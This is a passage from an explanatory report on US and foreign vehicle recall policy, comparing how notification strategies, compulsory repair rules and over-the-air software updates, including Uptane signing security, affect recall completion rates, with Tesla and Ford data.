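- **Insurer:** one manufacturer sent a joint notice with an insurer, using the insurer's contact details, and reported a completion rate 350% higher than for its usual notices.
- **Independent repair shops:** paying shops to refer owners to the nearest dealer almost doubled completion.
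- **Auction house:** a manufacturer that repaired cars at an auction facility in 2018 fixed about 90% of those with open recalls.

The auction result is the easiest to explain, because the car is already on the premises and nobody needs it to get to work. For the toll agency and the insurer, much of the gain may have come from having a working email or postal address. Some manufacturers found that, at certain points in their campaigns, vehicles with an owner's phone number on file had twice the completion rate of those without one. However, those owners may also be the ones who keep in touch with their dealer.

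Wording seems to matter too. The Takata Monitor found that "kill" and "explode" prompted more action than "defective" or "faulty." One manufacturer saw more repairs after it sent out postcards with Spanish, Chinese and Vietnamese added. Another got six times as many calls when it simplified its phone menu.

Five manufacturers told GAO that strategies for raising completion rates seem to become less effective over time, and NHTSA officials said that no single strategy always works. If two measures reach the same willing owners, using both will raise the rate by less than the sum of their separate gains. Cost also limits what manufacturers do voluntarily. NHTSA describes door-to-door canvassing as effective but expensive, and says many manufacturers have not bought better contact data because it is costly and can be unreliable.

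A manufacturer could run a simple controlled study by randomly choosing which owners get a DMV letter, sending the rest its usual notice, and comparing repairs after three months. NHTSA once required something close to this in a consent order, under which Fiat Chrysler had to develop and "scientifically test" a programme to make recall notices more effective. NHTSA's 2026 report cites no results from that test. It concludes that recall research, unlike research on smoking or seat-belt use, has no body of peer-reviewed work that can link a method of communication to repairs.

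### Making the repair compulsory

Some governments use penalties to get owners to return for repairs. In Germany, according to NHTSA, the regulator repeatedly reminds owners about open recalls and withdraws the registration of vehicles whose owners still don't comply. Manufacturers there must confirm that parts are available before they start a recall. Britain fines owners £2,500 for driving an unsafe vehicle, and insurers take open recalls into account after an accident.

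Japan and Australia temporarily refused to register cars with unrepaired Takata air bags, and those cars failed inspection. Australia's completion rate reached 99.9%, which NHTSA attributes to the registration ban. That is far above the US rate for the same defect, although NHTSA does not explain how Australia counted scrapped or untraceable cars. NHTSA gives no completion rates for Germany or Japan, so Australia is its only example with a measured result.

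The United States already has narrower rules of this kind. California will not renew the registration of a vehicle with an open emissions recall, and Maryland does not allow taxis and ride-hailing cars to operate with open safety recalls. Broader proposals have failed, including a 2003 New Jersey bill to ban registration of unrepaired vehicles and a 2015 federal bill to make repair a condition of renewal in every state.

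In December 2026, Eric Green, the trustee of a fund that compensates victims of Takata air bags, revived the idea of mandatory recall repairs. He asked officials in 56 states and territories to require completion of the recall at registration renewals, inspections and ownership transfers, EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion* (2026) reports. In a separate letter, he urged the 19 manufacturers to track down later owners in person. The fund expects well over 100 more claims in the next five years, according to ClubAlfa's *Takata, millions of "ticking timebombs" are still on US roads*.

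The main objection to a registration requirement is that, as NHTSA warns, it would disproportionately affect poorer households, people who do not speak English and families with limited transportation. An owner who can't take a day off for the repair could lose the legal right to drive to work.

Green says that young, elderly, low-income and non-English-speaking drivers are the most likely to be driving with an unrepaired Takata airbag inflator. Requiring repairs could help or harm these drivers, depending largely on how easy the repair is. Free towing, loaner cars and mobile repair would remove much of the burden, and manufacturers have already provided all three in the Takata recalls.

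Parts shortages are a harder problem for states that tie registration to recall repairs. A state that refused to renew registrations during the early Takata shortage would have penalized owners for a delay they could not control. Germany addresses this by requiring that parts be available first, and a state could also exempt any recall that has no remedy yet.

States would also need to know which cars have open recalls. Agencies in California, Texas, New York, five other states and Puerto Rico already use a free lookup service to check, according to CARFAX's *225,000 More Vehicles Receive "Do Not Drive" Warning for Takata Airbags*.

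Requiring recall repairs before registration would still miss cars that are driven unregistered, and it might lead some owners to let their registration lapse. NHTSA recommends a milder policy, in which the state tells owners about open recalls when they register but doesn't require the repair.

### The actions GAO's respondents would put first

GAO also asked people who work on recalls what the federal government should do. It selected 65 stakeholders from federal and state agencies, industry, and consumer and safety groups. In the first round, 40 of them answered open questions, and GAO condensed their suggestions into 25 possible actions. In the second round, 36 rated each action and chose up to five priorities. The most frequent choices were:

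| Action | Chose it as a priority (of 36) | Rated it effective (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Allow or require notice by email, text and similar means | 18 | 29 |
| Require recall alerts inside new vehicles | 14 | 27 |
| Require more ways to get a repair | 12 | 21 |
| Ensure enough replacement parts | 12 | 24 |
| Build a national database of vehicle status | 12 | 26 |

Compulsory repair was among the 25 actions but did not make the top five. Neither did working with insurers, DMVs and others to improve owners' contact data, although 32 of 36 respondents rated it effective, more than for any other action. GAO didn't ask respondents to consider cost or legal feasibility, and its sample can't represent everyone involved in recalls, so the results are best read as informed opinion about where the problems are.

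Two manufacturers warned that they may not have owners' current addresses and phone numbers, and that recall emails could end up in spam folders. NHTSA's proposed rule on electronic notice, which it revised in January 2025, would keep the recall letter and add electronic messages.

Alerts inside the car reach whoever is driving, so they work even when the manufacturer doesn't have the owner's current address. Some manufacturers began putting them in all their models with the 2024 model year. In a typical system, the message appears when the car starts and returns every seven days until the driver dismisses it. If the car is still unrepaired after 90 days, the cycle starts again. But the alerts don't help with the old cars that most need repair, and drivers can ignore them.

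A national database would show which cars are still in use, so manufacturers could stop searching for scrapped ones. One respondent pointed out that this would raise completion rates without any additional repairs. Others raised concerns about privacy.

Respondents were most clearly divided over a proposal to require more ways to get a repair. Four of the eight manufacturers in the survey opposed it. Mobile technicians cannot do a job that requires lifting the car, for example, and manufacturers would have to pay to set up the new services. The proposal also included over-the-air updates, which work only when the remedy is software.

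## How an over-the-air repair reaches a car

An over-the-air remedy spares the owner a trip to the dealer, but the software must pass through several steps between the manufacturer's servers and the car, and a car can miss the repair at any of them. Manufacturers have used the method in recalls for more than a decade. Envorso's *Over-the-Air (OTA) Update Status* (2026), which tracks NHTSA recall data, identifies a 2014 Tesla recall as the first widely recognized example. That recall corrected voltage fluctuations that could cause fires.

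### Choosing the cars and signing the software

The manufacturer starts with the VINs of the recalled vehicles. A modern car has dozens of electronic control units (ECUs), small computers that each run something such as the brakes, the steering or the battery, and two cars of the same model and year can contain different ones. The manufacturer therefore keeps a database of the hardware and software version of every ECU in every car, and uses it to match the update to each car. A car that is several versions behind may need an intermediate update first.

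The package can be a complete copy of the new software or a "delta," which contains only the differences from the old version. A delta is much smaller and downloads faster, but it works only on a car running the exact version it was made from.

Next, the manufacturer computes a hash of the package, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the file, and signs the hash with a private key. The car holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one. A valid signature proves that the software came from the manufacturer and that nobody changed it on the way. Because the check doesn't test whether the software works, a faulty update with a valid signature will install normally.

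### Releasing the update in stages

A manufacturer usually sends the update to a small group of cars first, watches for failures, and then sends it to larger groups. Suppose an update disables one car in every 1,000. Sending it to 2 million cars at once would disable about 2,000 of them. Sending it to 2,000 cars first would disable about two, and the chance of seeing at least one failure would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or 86%. With a first group of 3,000, the chance would be 95%.

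Releasing an update in stages catches common faults that appear quickly. If an update disabled one car in 100,000, there would be a 2% chance of the fault appearing in a first group of 2,000 cars. A fault that appears only in rare driving conditions could go undetected through every stage, and some updates have introduced new defects.

Releasing a recall update in stages leaves cars in the later groups with the original defect while they wait. The manufacturer has to weigh the danger of that defect against the danger of a bad update.

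### What happens in the car

The car periodically checks the manufacturer's servers for updates. When it finds one, it downloads it over a cellular or Wi-Fi connection, often in the background while someone is driving, and resumes the download if the connection drops. It then checks the update's signature and hash, and discards the update if either check fails.

An electronic control unit (ECU) generally can't do its normal job while new software replaces the old, so the car must be parked to install any update that affects driving, and its battery must have enough charge to finish. Some manufacturers install updates automatically overnight. Others ask the driver to accept the update or choose a time, and don't install it until the driver responds.

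The safest way to install software is to keep two copies of it. Engineers call this an A/B system:

1. The ECU runs from copy A, while the car writes the new software over copy B.
2. The car checks the hash of copy B and marks it as a version to try.
3. The ECU restarts from copy B and tests itself.
4. If the tests succeed, copy B becomes the normal version. If they fail, or the ECU doesn't start, it restarts from copy A.

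An electronic control unit (ECU) that keeps its old software while installing the new version in separate storage always has a working copy, even if the battery dies halfway. This takes twice the storage, which small, cheap ECUs often don't have. Those ECUs have to erase the old software before writing the new, so an interruption can leave them with neither. They may keep a small recovery program that can restart the installation, but if that fails too, a technician has to reload the software or replace the part.

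Some updates change several ECUs that must work together, such as those for braking and steering. If one installation fails, the car may have to return all of them to the old version.

After installing the update, the car sends its new version numbers to the manufacturer, which can then count it as remedied in its quarterly report to NHTSA. If the car has no connection then, the manufacturer's records show it as unrepaired until it reconnects. A car that fell back to copy A is as safe to drive as it was before the update, but it still has the defect.

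### Protecting the signing keys

The signature protects cars only while the private key stays secret. A thief with the key could send malicious software to every car that accepts its signatures. Uptane is an open framework designed to limit the damage from a stolen key. New York University, the University of Michigan's transportation institute and the Southwest Research Institute developed it with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security.

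The Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017) describes a trade-off the designers faced over where a manufacturer keeps its signing key. If the key is on a server connected to the internet (an online key), the manufacturer can give each car its own instructions within seconds, but anyone who breaks into the server can sign instructions too. If the key is on a device that isn't connected to anything (an offline key), it is much harder to steal, but a person has to fetch the device for every signature, so the manufacturer can't tailor updates to individual cars or quickly block a faulty update.

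Uptane uses both offline and online keys, in two separate repositories. The image repository lists all the software the manufacturer has approved and is signed with offline keys. Renesas, a chipmaker, notes that using the offline keys requires physical access, and that a manufacturer can add protections such as two-factor authentication. The director repository, signed with online keys, specifies which of the approved packages a particular car should install. It matches packages to cars using the manufacturer's inventory of vehicles, according to PlaxidityX's *Uptane*.

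A car that performs Uptane's full check installs a package only if the director and image repositories both list the same file, with the same hash and size. If an attacker steals only the director's online keys and orders a car to install malicious software, the car rejects it because the image repository doesn't list that file. The attacker could still block updates or order a bad combination of genuine packages. An attacker who steals only the image repository's offline keys can add a malicious file to its approved list but can't order any car to install it.

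Within each repository, Uptane divides the signing among four roles, each with its own keys. The Uptane standard defines them as follows:

| Role | What it signs | Attack it helps to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid public keys for all four roles | Continued use of a stolen key, which root can revoke |
| Targets | The hash and size of each software package | Installation of altered or unapproved software |
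| Snapshot | The set of packages released at the same time | Mixing packages from different releases |
| Timestamp | Whether anything new is available | Hiding a new update so that cars keep the old software |

The last column matters in a recall because an attacker who can't install anything might still keep cars from receiving notice that a remedy exists, which would leave the defect in place.

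Because the roles are divided, the theft of one key does not necessarily compromise the whole system, according to Uptane. The root keys need the most protection because they can replace all the others. A manufacturer can require several people to sign with separate root keys before any change takes effect.

Small ECUs are the weak point. Some have too little memory or are too slow to check both repositories, so Uptane lets them make a partial check, which covers only the director's instructions. The main ECU, which downloads the update and passes it to the others, must always make the full check. Uptane's deployment guidance warns that an attacker who has the director's targets key, and a way to send software to an ECU that makes only the partial check, could install malicious software on it. It therefore recommends the full check wherever the hardware allows it.

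### Where cars drop out

| Step | What can stop the car | What the manufacturer can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting | It has no modem, or its modem uses a network that has closed | Use Wi-Fi if the car has it, or a dealer |
| Connecting | The owner's data subscription has lapsed | Restore the link for the recall, use Wi-Fi, or use a dealer |
| Downloading | The file is too large for the cellular link, and the owner never connects to Wi-Fi | Send a smaller file, or use a dealer |
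| Matching | The car's hardware is too old to run the new software | Write a version for the old hardware, or replace the computer |
| Matching | The defective ECU can't receive software remotely | Load the software at a dealer |
| Accepting | The owner ignores or refuses the prompt | Send reminders and the recall letter |
| Installing | The battery is too low, or the installation fails | Try again, then use a dealer |

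When a carrier shuts down a network, many cars can lose their connection at once. AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon shut down their 3G networks in 2022, and cars whose modems couldn't use anything newer lost their cellular link unless the manufacturer or owner replaced the hardware. By 2040, carriers will probably want to close the networks that most cars on the road depend on. As with dealer remedies, the oldest cars are the most likely to miss an over-the-air repair.

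Subscriptions also raise a legal question, because a recall remedy has to be free. A manufacturer that ties a car's data connection to a paid plan probably cannot require the owner to renew the plan to get a recall repair, so it needs another way to deliver the software.

TecnoAndroid's Italian article *NHTSA punta sui richiami OTA per riparare le auto senza officina* advises owners to keep the car connected to their home network and install updates promptly, since an update can't reach a car that stays offline.

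An over-the-air update can miss a substantial share of the recalled cars even if few are lost at each step. Suppose, using invented figures, that 97% of the cars have a working link, 98% of those have compatible hardware, 96% of those have owners who accept the update, and 99% of those install it successfully. The update then repairs 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.99, or about 90%, of the cars, and the manufacturer has to remedy the remaining 10% some other way.

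Many software recalls still require in-person service for every car. Manufacturers issued 24 software recalls in 2026 through March 10, and Envorso's *Software Recall Statistics* (2026) classifies 12 of them as over-the-air. Those 12 covered 85% of the 6.4 million vehicles involved. Owners of the other vehicles, nearly a million, had to go to a dealer or wait for a technician to get new software. Envorso counts a recall as over-the-air if the description of the remedy mentions it, so the 85% may include some cars that need a dealer too. The figure also does not measure how many cars have received the update.

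### When an update is legally a recall

A software update that corrects a safety defect is a recall, even if the owner never has to do anything. Most updates manufacturers send, such as new maps or radio fixes, have nothing to do with safety and are not recalls.

NHTSA (2021) stated that position in a letter to Tesla on October 12. In September, Tesla had sent some cars an update to help Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, detect the flashing lights of emergency vehicles in the dark, but it had not filed a recall. The agency had begun investigating Autopilot in August after several Teslas crashed into emergency vehicles stopped on highways, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021).

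In the letter, NHTSA told Tesla that a manufacturer must file a recall notice on time if it uses an over-the-air update to reduce an unreasonable safety risk from a defect. The usual deadline is five working days after the manufacturer knew or should have known of the defect. The agency asked Tesla whether it would file a recall for the update and, if not, to give its technical or legal reasons. It also asked why some cars could not accept the update.

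NHTSA also asked whether the update would have changed the timing or outcome of each crash in the investigation. If it would have prevented the crashes, that would be evidence that the update corrected a defect, but not proof. Almost any new safety feature could have prevented some past crash, and adding one doesn't mean that cars without it are defective. A manufacturer could argue that the old software worked as designed, and NHTSA could reply that a design can itself be an unreasonable risk.

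The letter did not rule that the update was a recall, but the investigation continued and led to a recall of Autopilot in December 2023. The letter does make clear that the legal test is why the manufacturer issued the update, not how it delivered it. Without that rule, a manufacturer could correct a dangerous defect without telling anyone. Owners whose cars missed the update would not know they were still at risk, and NHTSA would have no completion reports showing how many cars had missed it.

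An over-the-air remedy carries the same duties as a dealer remedy, including the Part 573 report, the quarterly reports and the letter to owners. Tesla owners can get a letter about a repair their cars have already received. In 2024, Tesla recalled about 700,000 vehicles over a fault in the tire-pressure warning system and sent the fix before the formal notice. Owners got letters weeks later, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *美国 NHTSA 推进车辆召回机制改革，OTA 升级成提升修复率核心路径*.

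A recall letter can't improve completion among owners whose cars have already installed the update. It is more useful to owners whose cars have been offline, and the manufacturer can identify them from the version numbers that cars report. Sending letters only to owners of offline cars would save money, but it would rely on records that NHTSA can't check, and owners of updated cars might never learn that their cars had a safety defect.

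### The dispute over the word "recall"

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, and many Tesla investors and fans have urged NHTSA to stop using "recall" for software fixes. They argue that the word suggests a trip to the dealer and makes Tesla's record look worse than it is. CarDealershipGuy News (2024) reports that Tesla recalled 5.1 million vehicles in 2024, more than any other manufacturer, but only about 39,000 of them (less than 1%) needed a physical repair. Ford recalled just over 4 million, and more than 3 million of those needed one.

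These figures show that a count of recalled vehicles is a poor measure of how much trouble a manufacturer causes its owners, but not that Tesla's defects were less dangerous. Software faults can cause crashes too, and an easy repair doesn't reduce the risk to people who drive the car before it is fixed.

In December 2024, NHTSA began to distinguish over-the-air recalls from those that need a dealer visit, according to CarDealershipGuy News. This seems a reasonable compromise, because owners can see whether they need to do anything, and over-the-air repairs are still called recalls and carry the same legal duties.

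### Proposals to change the US rules

The main US proposals concern how owners are notified. NHTSA's *Updated Means of Providing Recall Notification* (2025) describes how manufacturers would send the electronic messages that Congress wants added to the recall letter. Manufacturers would first have to make all reasonable efforts to contact each owner individually by electronic means, then use broader methods such as social media to reach the rest. Messages on the car's screen and over-the-air alerts could count as electronic notice. Toyota warned that drivers would have to scroll through the full legal text on a screen and might not read it, and NHTSA loosened its requirements for the content of electronic messages.

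Manufacturers' trade groups argued that Congress had not meant to require electronic notice in every recall, but NHTSA disagreed. Its proposal would require both a letter and an electronic message for a recall with an over-the-air remedy, which would increase the paperwork for software fixes. The electronic requirement would apply only to recalls filed at least a year after a final rule.

NHTSA has since shown interest in relying less on mail. It held a workshop on November 5, 2026, on communicating recall risk and raising completion rates, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026). IT之家 reports that NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said there that the number of cars repaired matters more than the number of letters sent. He said the agency regulates over-the-air recalls like any others but is looking for more flexible ways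 to notify owners. The agency was taking public comments until December 5.

Congress is considering its own change to recall notices. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in February as H.R. 7389, would have let manufacturers send the notices by email instead of by post unless an owner asked for certified mail. The House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026), dated May 19, would instead require a letter unless an owner asked for electronic notice only. The later version is safer for owners whose email address is out of date, but it would save less money because few owners are likely to ask for electronic notice only.

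A section of the February bill could also have affected updates like Tesla's. The duty to notify would not have applied until the manufacturer itself decided that there was a safety defect or noncompliance. The manufacturer would still have had to make that decision in good faith, but the section would have weakened NHTSA's position that the time limit for notifying starts when a manufacturer should have known of the problem. A company that sent a fix while maintaining that nothing was defective would have had a stronger defense. The May version's table of contents lists no such section.

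The bill has since advanced for a vote of the full House, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *House Advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026 for Full Vote*. Its recall provisions do not create a separate category for over-the-air remedies. The February text would have had NHTSA study whether the VIN system should cover more features of a car, including its ability to receive over-the-air updates. This could eventually help regulators estimate how many recalled cars an update can reach.

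### UN Regulation 156

The US rules apply mainly after a manufacturer finds a defect. Many other countries also regulate how manufacturers manage software updates, through a United Nations regulation that entered into force on January 22, 2021 (UNECE, *UN Regulation No 156*, 2021). It covers cars, trucks, trailers and farm vehicles that permit software updates. The European Union has required all new cars to comply since July 2024. The Gulf states' standards body, GSO, has also adopted the regulation (GSO, 2024).

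The regulation works through type approval, in which an authority must approve a vehicle model before the manufacturer can sell it. To get approval, the manufacturer needs an audited software update management system, meaning procedures for identifying the cars an update is meant for, checking that it is compatible and keeping records. According to itemis' *UNECE R156*, the manufacturer must also keep proof of the software installed on each vehicle type and determine whether each update affects the approval. If one does, the manufacturer must return to the authority before releasing it, which could delay an urgent fix.

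The regulation also makes several of the steps described above legal requirements for over-the-air updates. The car must have enough power to finish the installation and recover from a failure. If an update fails, the car must return to its previous software or enter a safe state. If installing while driving might be unsafe, the manufacturer must ensure that nobody can drive the car during the installation. The driver must be able to learn beforehand what an update will change and afterward whether it succeeded, but these requirements do not give the driver a right to refuse it.

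Software for a regulated function can carry an identification number. UL Solutions, a testing company, gives the example of steering, which falls under UN Regulation 79. The software's number would begin with "RX79," followed by the manufacturer's code for that version. An inspector can read the number from a car and compare it with the approved version's number. This could provide the independent check on individual cars that NHTSA lacks.

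A September 2025 proposal to amend the UN regulation, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025), would require certificates to state which version of the regulation they cover, because new requirements may force manufacturers to change their systems. The United States does not use this type-approval system. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance, which covers software updates, is voluntary.

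## Over-the-air and dealer recalls compared

NHTSA officials told GAO that over-the-air recalls have very high completion rates because owners have to do very little. They said these recalls were a small but growing share of the total and expected them to raise completion rates in the future. GAO's report gives no figures for the claim of high completion rates. Manufacturers' quarterly reports on individual recalls support it, although most of the evidence comes from Tesla.

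### Completion rates by type of remedy

In 2022, Tesla recalled about 1.1 million cars because their power windows might not reverse properly after hitting an obstruction. The remedy was an over-the-air update, according to CarPro. Tesla used the same method in two larger recalls in 2024, one for warning lights with the wrong font size (Automotive Fleet, *Tesla Recalls 2.2M Vehicles for Incorrect Font Size on Warning Lights*, 2024) and one for software that might not detect an open hood (Automotive Fleet, *Tesla Recalls Over 1.8 Million Vehicles Due to Potential Hood Issue*). Tesla's repair counts for the three recalls appear in NHTSA's *Recall Annual Report 22V702* (2026), *Recall Quarterly Report 24V-051* (2025) and *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026).

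Tesla also recalls cars for faults that software can't fix, so the two kinds of remedy can be compared within one company. NHTSA's quarterly reports on these recalls cover incorrectly reassembled seat-belt anchors (*Recall Quarterly Report 22V-798*, 2024), trim that could come off a truck bed (*Recall Quarterly Report 24V457*, 2026), loose roof trim (*Recall Quarterly Report 24V615*, 2026), and accelerator pedals that could get trapped (*Recall Quarterly Report 24V276*, 2025).

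Ford delivered software updates differently in two small recalls. In one, only dealers could install the update, according to a recall summary titled *Ford Motor Company*. In the other, Ford told dealers that they could install the update but that it had also sent the update over the air.

The table gives completion rates for all of these and for three large recalls from NHTSA's 2025 list of eighth-quarter rates. That list does not include the type of remedy.

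| Recall | Vehicles | Remedy | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla 24V051, warning-light font | 2,193,869 | Over the air | 98.1% (4th quarter) |
| Tesla 24V554, open hood | 1,849,638 | Over the air | 98.9% (5th), 99.3% (8th) |
| Tesla 22V702, windows | 1,096,762 | Over the air | 98.6% (5th), 99.3% (8th) |
| Ford 23V801, control-module software | 5,118 | Over the air or dealer | 99.9% (8th) |
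| Ford 23V507, windows | 1,339 | Software, dealer only | 73.3% (8th) |
| Tesla 22V798, seat-belt anchors | 24,064 | Physical repair | 67.5% (5th), 78.9% (8th) |
| Tesla 24V457, truck-bed trim | 12,150 | Physical repair | 84.4% (5th), 86.7% (6th) |
| Tesla 24V615, roof trim | 9,136 | Physical repair | 55.7% (5th) |
| Tesla 24V276, trapped pedal | 3,878 | Physical repair | 91.8% (5th) |
| Ford 23V162 | 1,280,726 | Not listed | 39.2% (8th) |
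| Honda 23V431 | 1,209,673 | Not listed | 84.0% (8th) |
| General Motors 22V903 | 740,108 | Not listed | 96.7% (8th) |

By the fifth quarter, Tesla had remedied 98.8% of the cars in its window and hood recalls combined, but only 71.4% of the vehicles in its four physical recalls. Differences between manufacturers can't explain this gap. But the physical recalls are far smaller and their completion rates vary widely, so the 71.4% is a rough figure.

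Tesla's other recalls in NHTSA's 2025 list fit the same pattern. The five largest, each covering at least 29,348 cars, had eighth-quarter completion rates between 96.5% and 99.7%. The other seven, each covering at most 15,869 cars, had rates between 69.4% and 88.7%, and a combined rate of about 85%. No recall had a rate between 88.7% and 96.5%, so the two groups probably correspond to two kinds of remedy.

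Two more Tesla recalls probably belong with the over-the-air group. Tesla had remedied 99.4% of 594,894 cars with a pedestrian-warning fault by the fifth quarter (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 22V-235*, 2023) and 99.0% of 54,676 cars with a brake-fluid warning fault (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 23V679*, 2025). Neither report gives the remedy, but Tesla's own numbers for both recalls have "00" in the middle, like those for the three confirmed over-the-air recalls and unlike those for the four physical recalls.

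The most direct comparison between delivery methods comes from two recalls for windows that might not reverse when something was in the way. Both were remedied with software, which Tesla delivered over the air and Ford installed only at dealers. By the eighth quarter, Tesla had remedied 99.3% of its vehicles and Ford 73.3%. Age can't explain the difference because Ford's vehicles were new 2023 Super Duty trucks, and parts shortages can't because a software remedy needs no replacement part. The trip to the dealer is therefore the most likely reason, although one recall of 1,339 trucks is weak evidence. Many Super Duty owners may use their trucks for work and find it hard to spare them.

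Ford's 99.9% rate in the recall that offered both over-the-air and dealer repairs is harder to interpret, because Ford also told dealers to pick up vehicles and return them after the repair, so owners had little to do either way. There is little evidence from large recalls by manufacturers other than Tesla. General Motors' 96.7% rate could reflect either an over-the-air remedy or a successful dealer campaign on new cars.

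### Adjusting for the age of the cars

A car needs a working data connection to receive an over-the-air repair, so these recalls mostly involve fairly new cars. Newer cars also have high completion rates in dealer recalls, so over-the-air recalls are more fairly compared with the 84.1% completion rate NHTSA gives for recalls whose oldest vehicle was at most three years old than with the 62.1% average for major manufacturers. The same 2025 NHTSA study gives a usual rate of around 87% for newer vehicles.

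Suppose a manufacturer recalls 2 million cars:

| Completion rate | Cars left unrepaired |
|---|---|
| 62% (average recall) | 760,000 |
| 84% (recall of new cars) | 320,000 |
| 99% (over-the-air recall) | 20,000 |

Delivering the recall over the air repairs an estimated 300,000 more cars than a dealer recall would. The difference from the average recall is larger, at 740,000 cars, but about 60% of it (440,000 cars) reflects the age of the cars. The effect of the delivery method is still large, since the dealer recall leaves 16 times as many cars unrepaired.

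The 84% benchmark may overstate the completion rate of dealer recalls. NHTSA's age groups cover recalls by all light-vehicle manufacturers, so they probably include some of Tesla's over-the-air recalls, which would raise the average. The 62.1% figure covers 13 major manufacturers, not including Tesla. NHTSA puts Tesla in a category of other manufacturers, whose combined rate rose from 40.5% for 2021 recalls to 91.8% for 2022 recalls. Tesla's window and pedestrian-warning recalls, which covered 1.7 million cars in total, may account for much of that increase.

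Tesla's truck-bed recall is a useful check on the benchmark. It must involve the Cybertruck, the company's only pickup, which first went on sale as a 2024 model. The trucks were almost new and needed a physical repair. By the fifth quarter, 84.4% had received it, almost exactly NHTSA's average for new vehicles.

Age also seems to matter much less when the remedy arrives over the air. Tesla's font recall included Model S cars from as early as 2012, so NHTSA would group it with recalls of vehicles ten or more years old, which average 34.2% completion. That comparison exaggerates Tesla's advantage because most of the cars were much newer. The hood recall covered 1.85 million cars, all from model years 2020 to 2024, while the font recall covered 2.19 million, which suggests that very roughly 340,000 of those were older.

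By the fourth quarter, 40,726 cars in the font recall remained unrepaired. Even if all of them were among those 340,000 older cars, about 88% of the older cars had received the update. This figure is approximate because the two recalls do not cover exactly the same newer cars. It is still well above the 62.6% average for recalls whose oldest vehicle was four to nine years old, so an over-the-air remedy may help most with older cars, as long as they can still connect.

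Parts shortages also delay dealer recalls. Software remedies avoid these delays whether they are installed over the air or at a dealer, so some of the advantage of over-the-air recalls comes from using software instead of parts. Separate completion rates for dealer-installed software would be the best way to estimate how much, but NHTSA does not publish them.

### What manufacturers count as remedied

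NHTSA's definition of a remedied vehicle does not specify whether an over-the-air repair counts when the manufacturer sends the software, when the car installs it, or when the car confirms the installation. A manufacturer that counted every update it sent could report a completion rate close to 100% even if many cars had never installed the software.

Tesla's figures suggest that it counts cars when they install an update, not when it releases one. The total for its window recall was still rising in the eighth quarter, and rose by another 1,077 cars during 2025. We would expect this slow increase if a few cars came back online and installed the update each month, but it would be harder to explain if Tesla counted cars at release. The evidence is indirect, however, and NHTSA has said that it can't verify manufacturers' counts.

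Tesla also removes no cars from the denominator when calculating its rates. In all nine reports above, it lists none as unreachable, scrapped, stolen or exported. Some of its recalled cars must have been in serious crashes or left the country, so the 6,479 cars still unrepaired in the window recall at the end of 2025 probably include some that no longer exist. The true rate for cars in use may be slightly higher than 99.4%. Tesla's physical recalls also count such cars, so their completion rates may look somewhat worse than those of manufacturers that deduct them.

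Dealer counts can be too high as well. In November 2024, Ford reviewed three recall campaigns in which dealers had installed software with a Ford service tool, and found that it did not have enough data to confirm that the vehicles had received the correct software. In December, the company formed a team to audit every software campaign that used the tool, starting with those for safety and compliance, and told NHTSA about the problem. If some of the vehicles had the wrong software, Ford overcounted its completed repairs, and the gap between dealer and over-the-air completion rates is wider than reported.

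A high completion rate does not prove that a remedy went over the air. Ford's recall of 691,133 vehicles reached 99.1% by the eighth quarter, the highest rate in NHTSA's 2025 list among non-Tesla recalls of more than 500,000 vehicles. But the fault was missing instructions for the head restraints, according to NHTSA's *Recall Annual Report 23V420* (2026), which does not give the remedy. A manufacturer might supply the instructions without any work on the vehicle.

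Recalls that use both remedies make the comparison harder still. In a Ford recall of more than a million vehicles with faulty rearview cameras, dealers would update some models and others would receive the software over the air, according to Automotive Dive. The quarterly reports will combine both groups into a single completion rate. If half the vehicles reached 99% over the air and the other half reached 73% at dealers, the reported rate would be 86%.

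For monitoring purposes, NHTSA's 2025 study classifies any recall with an over-the-air remedy as high risk, along with air bag recalls and recalls of more than 150,000 light vehicles. The agency doesn't explain why it includes over-the-air recalls, but the classification gives it a reason to look more closely at the manufacturers' counts.

### How quickly each kind of repair reaches cars

Over-the-air recalls also reach most of their cars much sooner. The table below compares Tesla's three confirmed over-the-air recalls with three of its physical ones and shows the number of days from the start of owner notification to the end of the first quarter. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2025) covers the early quarters of the hood recall.

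| Recall | Remedy | Days in first quarter | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | Over the air | 0 | 67.3% | 93.3% |
| Open hood | Over the air | 8 | 89.9% | 97.7% |
| Warning-light font | Over the air | 39 | 87.1% | 96.5% |
| Trapped pedal | Physical repair | 12 | 50.3% | 72.3% |
| Truck-bed trim | Physical repair | 43 | 20.1% | 59.0% |
| Roof trim | Physical repair | 78 | 25.7% | 37.4% |

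Tesla expected to mail letters to owners in the window recall in November 2022 but began notifying them on March 31, 2023, the last day of the quarter. It reported that it had remedied 738,655 cars by the end of that quarter, about two-thirds of those recalled. Many of them must have received the update before the official count began.

Because of these early repairs, first-quarter rates do not reliably measure repair speed. The first quarter also varies in length from less than a day to 78 days, and Tesla can start repairs before notifying owners in physical recalls too. The second quarter is better for comparison. By then, the over-the-air recalls had all passed 93%, while the highest rate among the physical recalls in the table was 72.3%.

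Speed matters for safety because a defective car is dangerous for as long as its owner drives it. One measure of exposure is the share of cars still unrepaired at the end of each quarter, averaged over the first five quarters. It was 3.3% in the hood recall, which had an over-the-air remedy, and 36.2% in the truck-bed recall, which had a physical one. In a recall of 2 million cars, those averages would mean about 66,000 and 724,000 unrepaired cars at the end of a typical quarter. The two defects are not equally dangerous, but the fifth-quarter completion rates alone, 98.9% and 84.4%, understate the difference in exposure.

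The few cars still unrepaired after the first year continue to get repaired. In the window recall, the number of unrepaired cars fell from 15,314 in the fifth quarter to 7,556 in the eighth, so about half of the remaining cars received the update in those nine months. In the hood recall, the number fell by about a third over the same period, to 13,006.

### How many recalls software can fix

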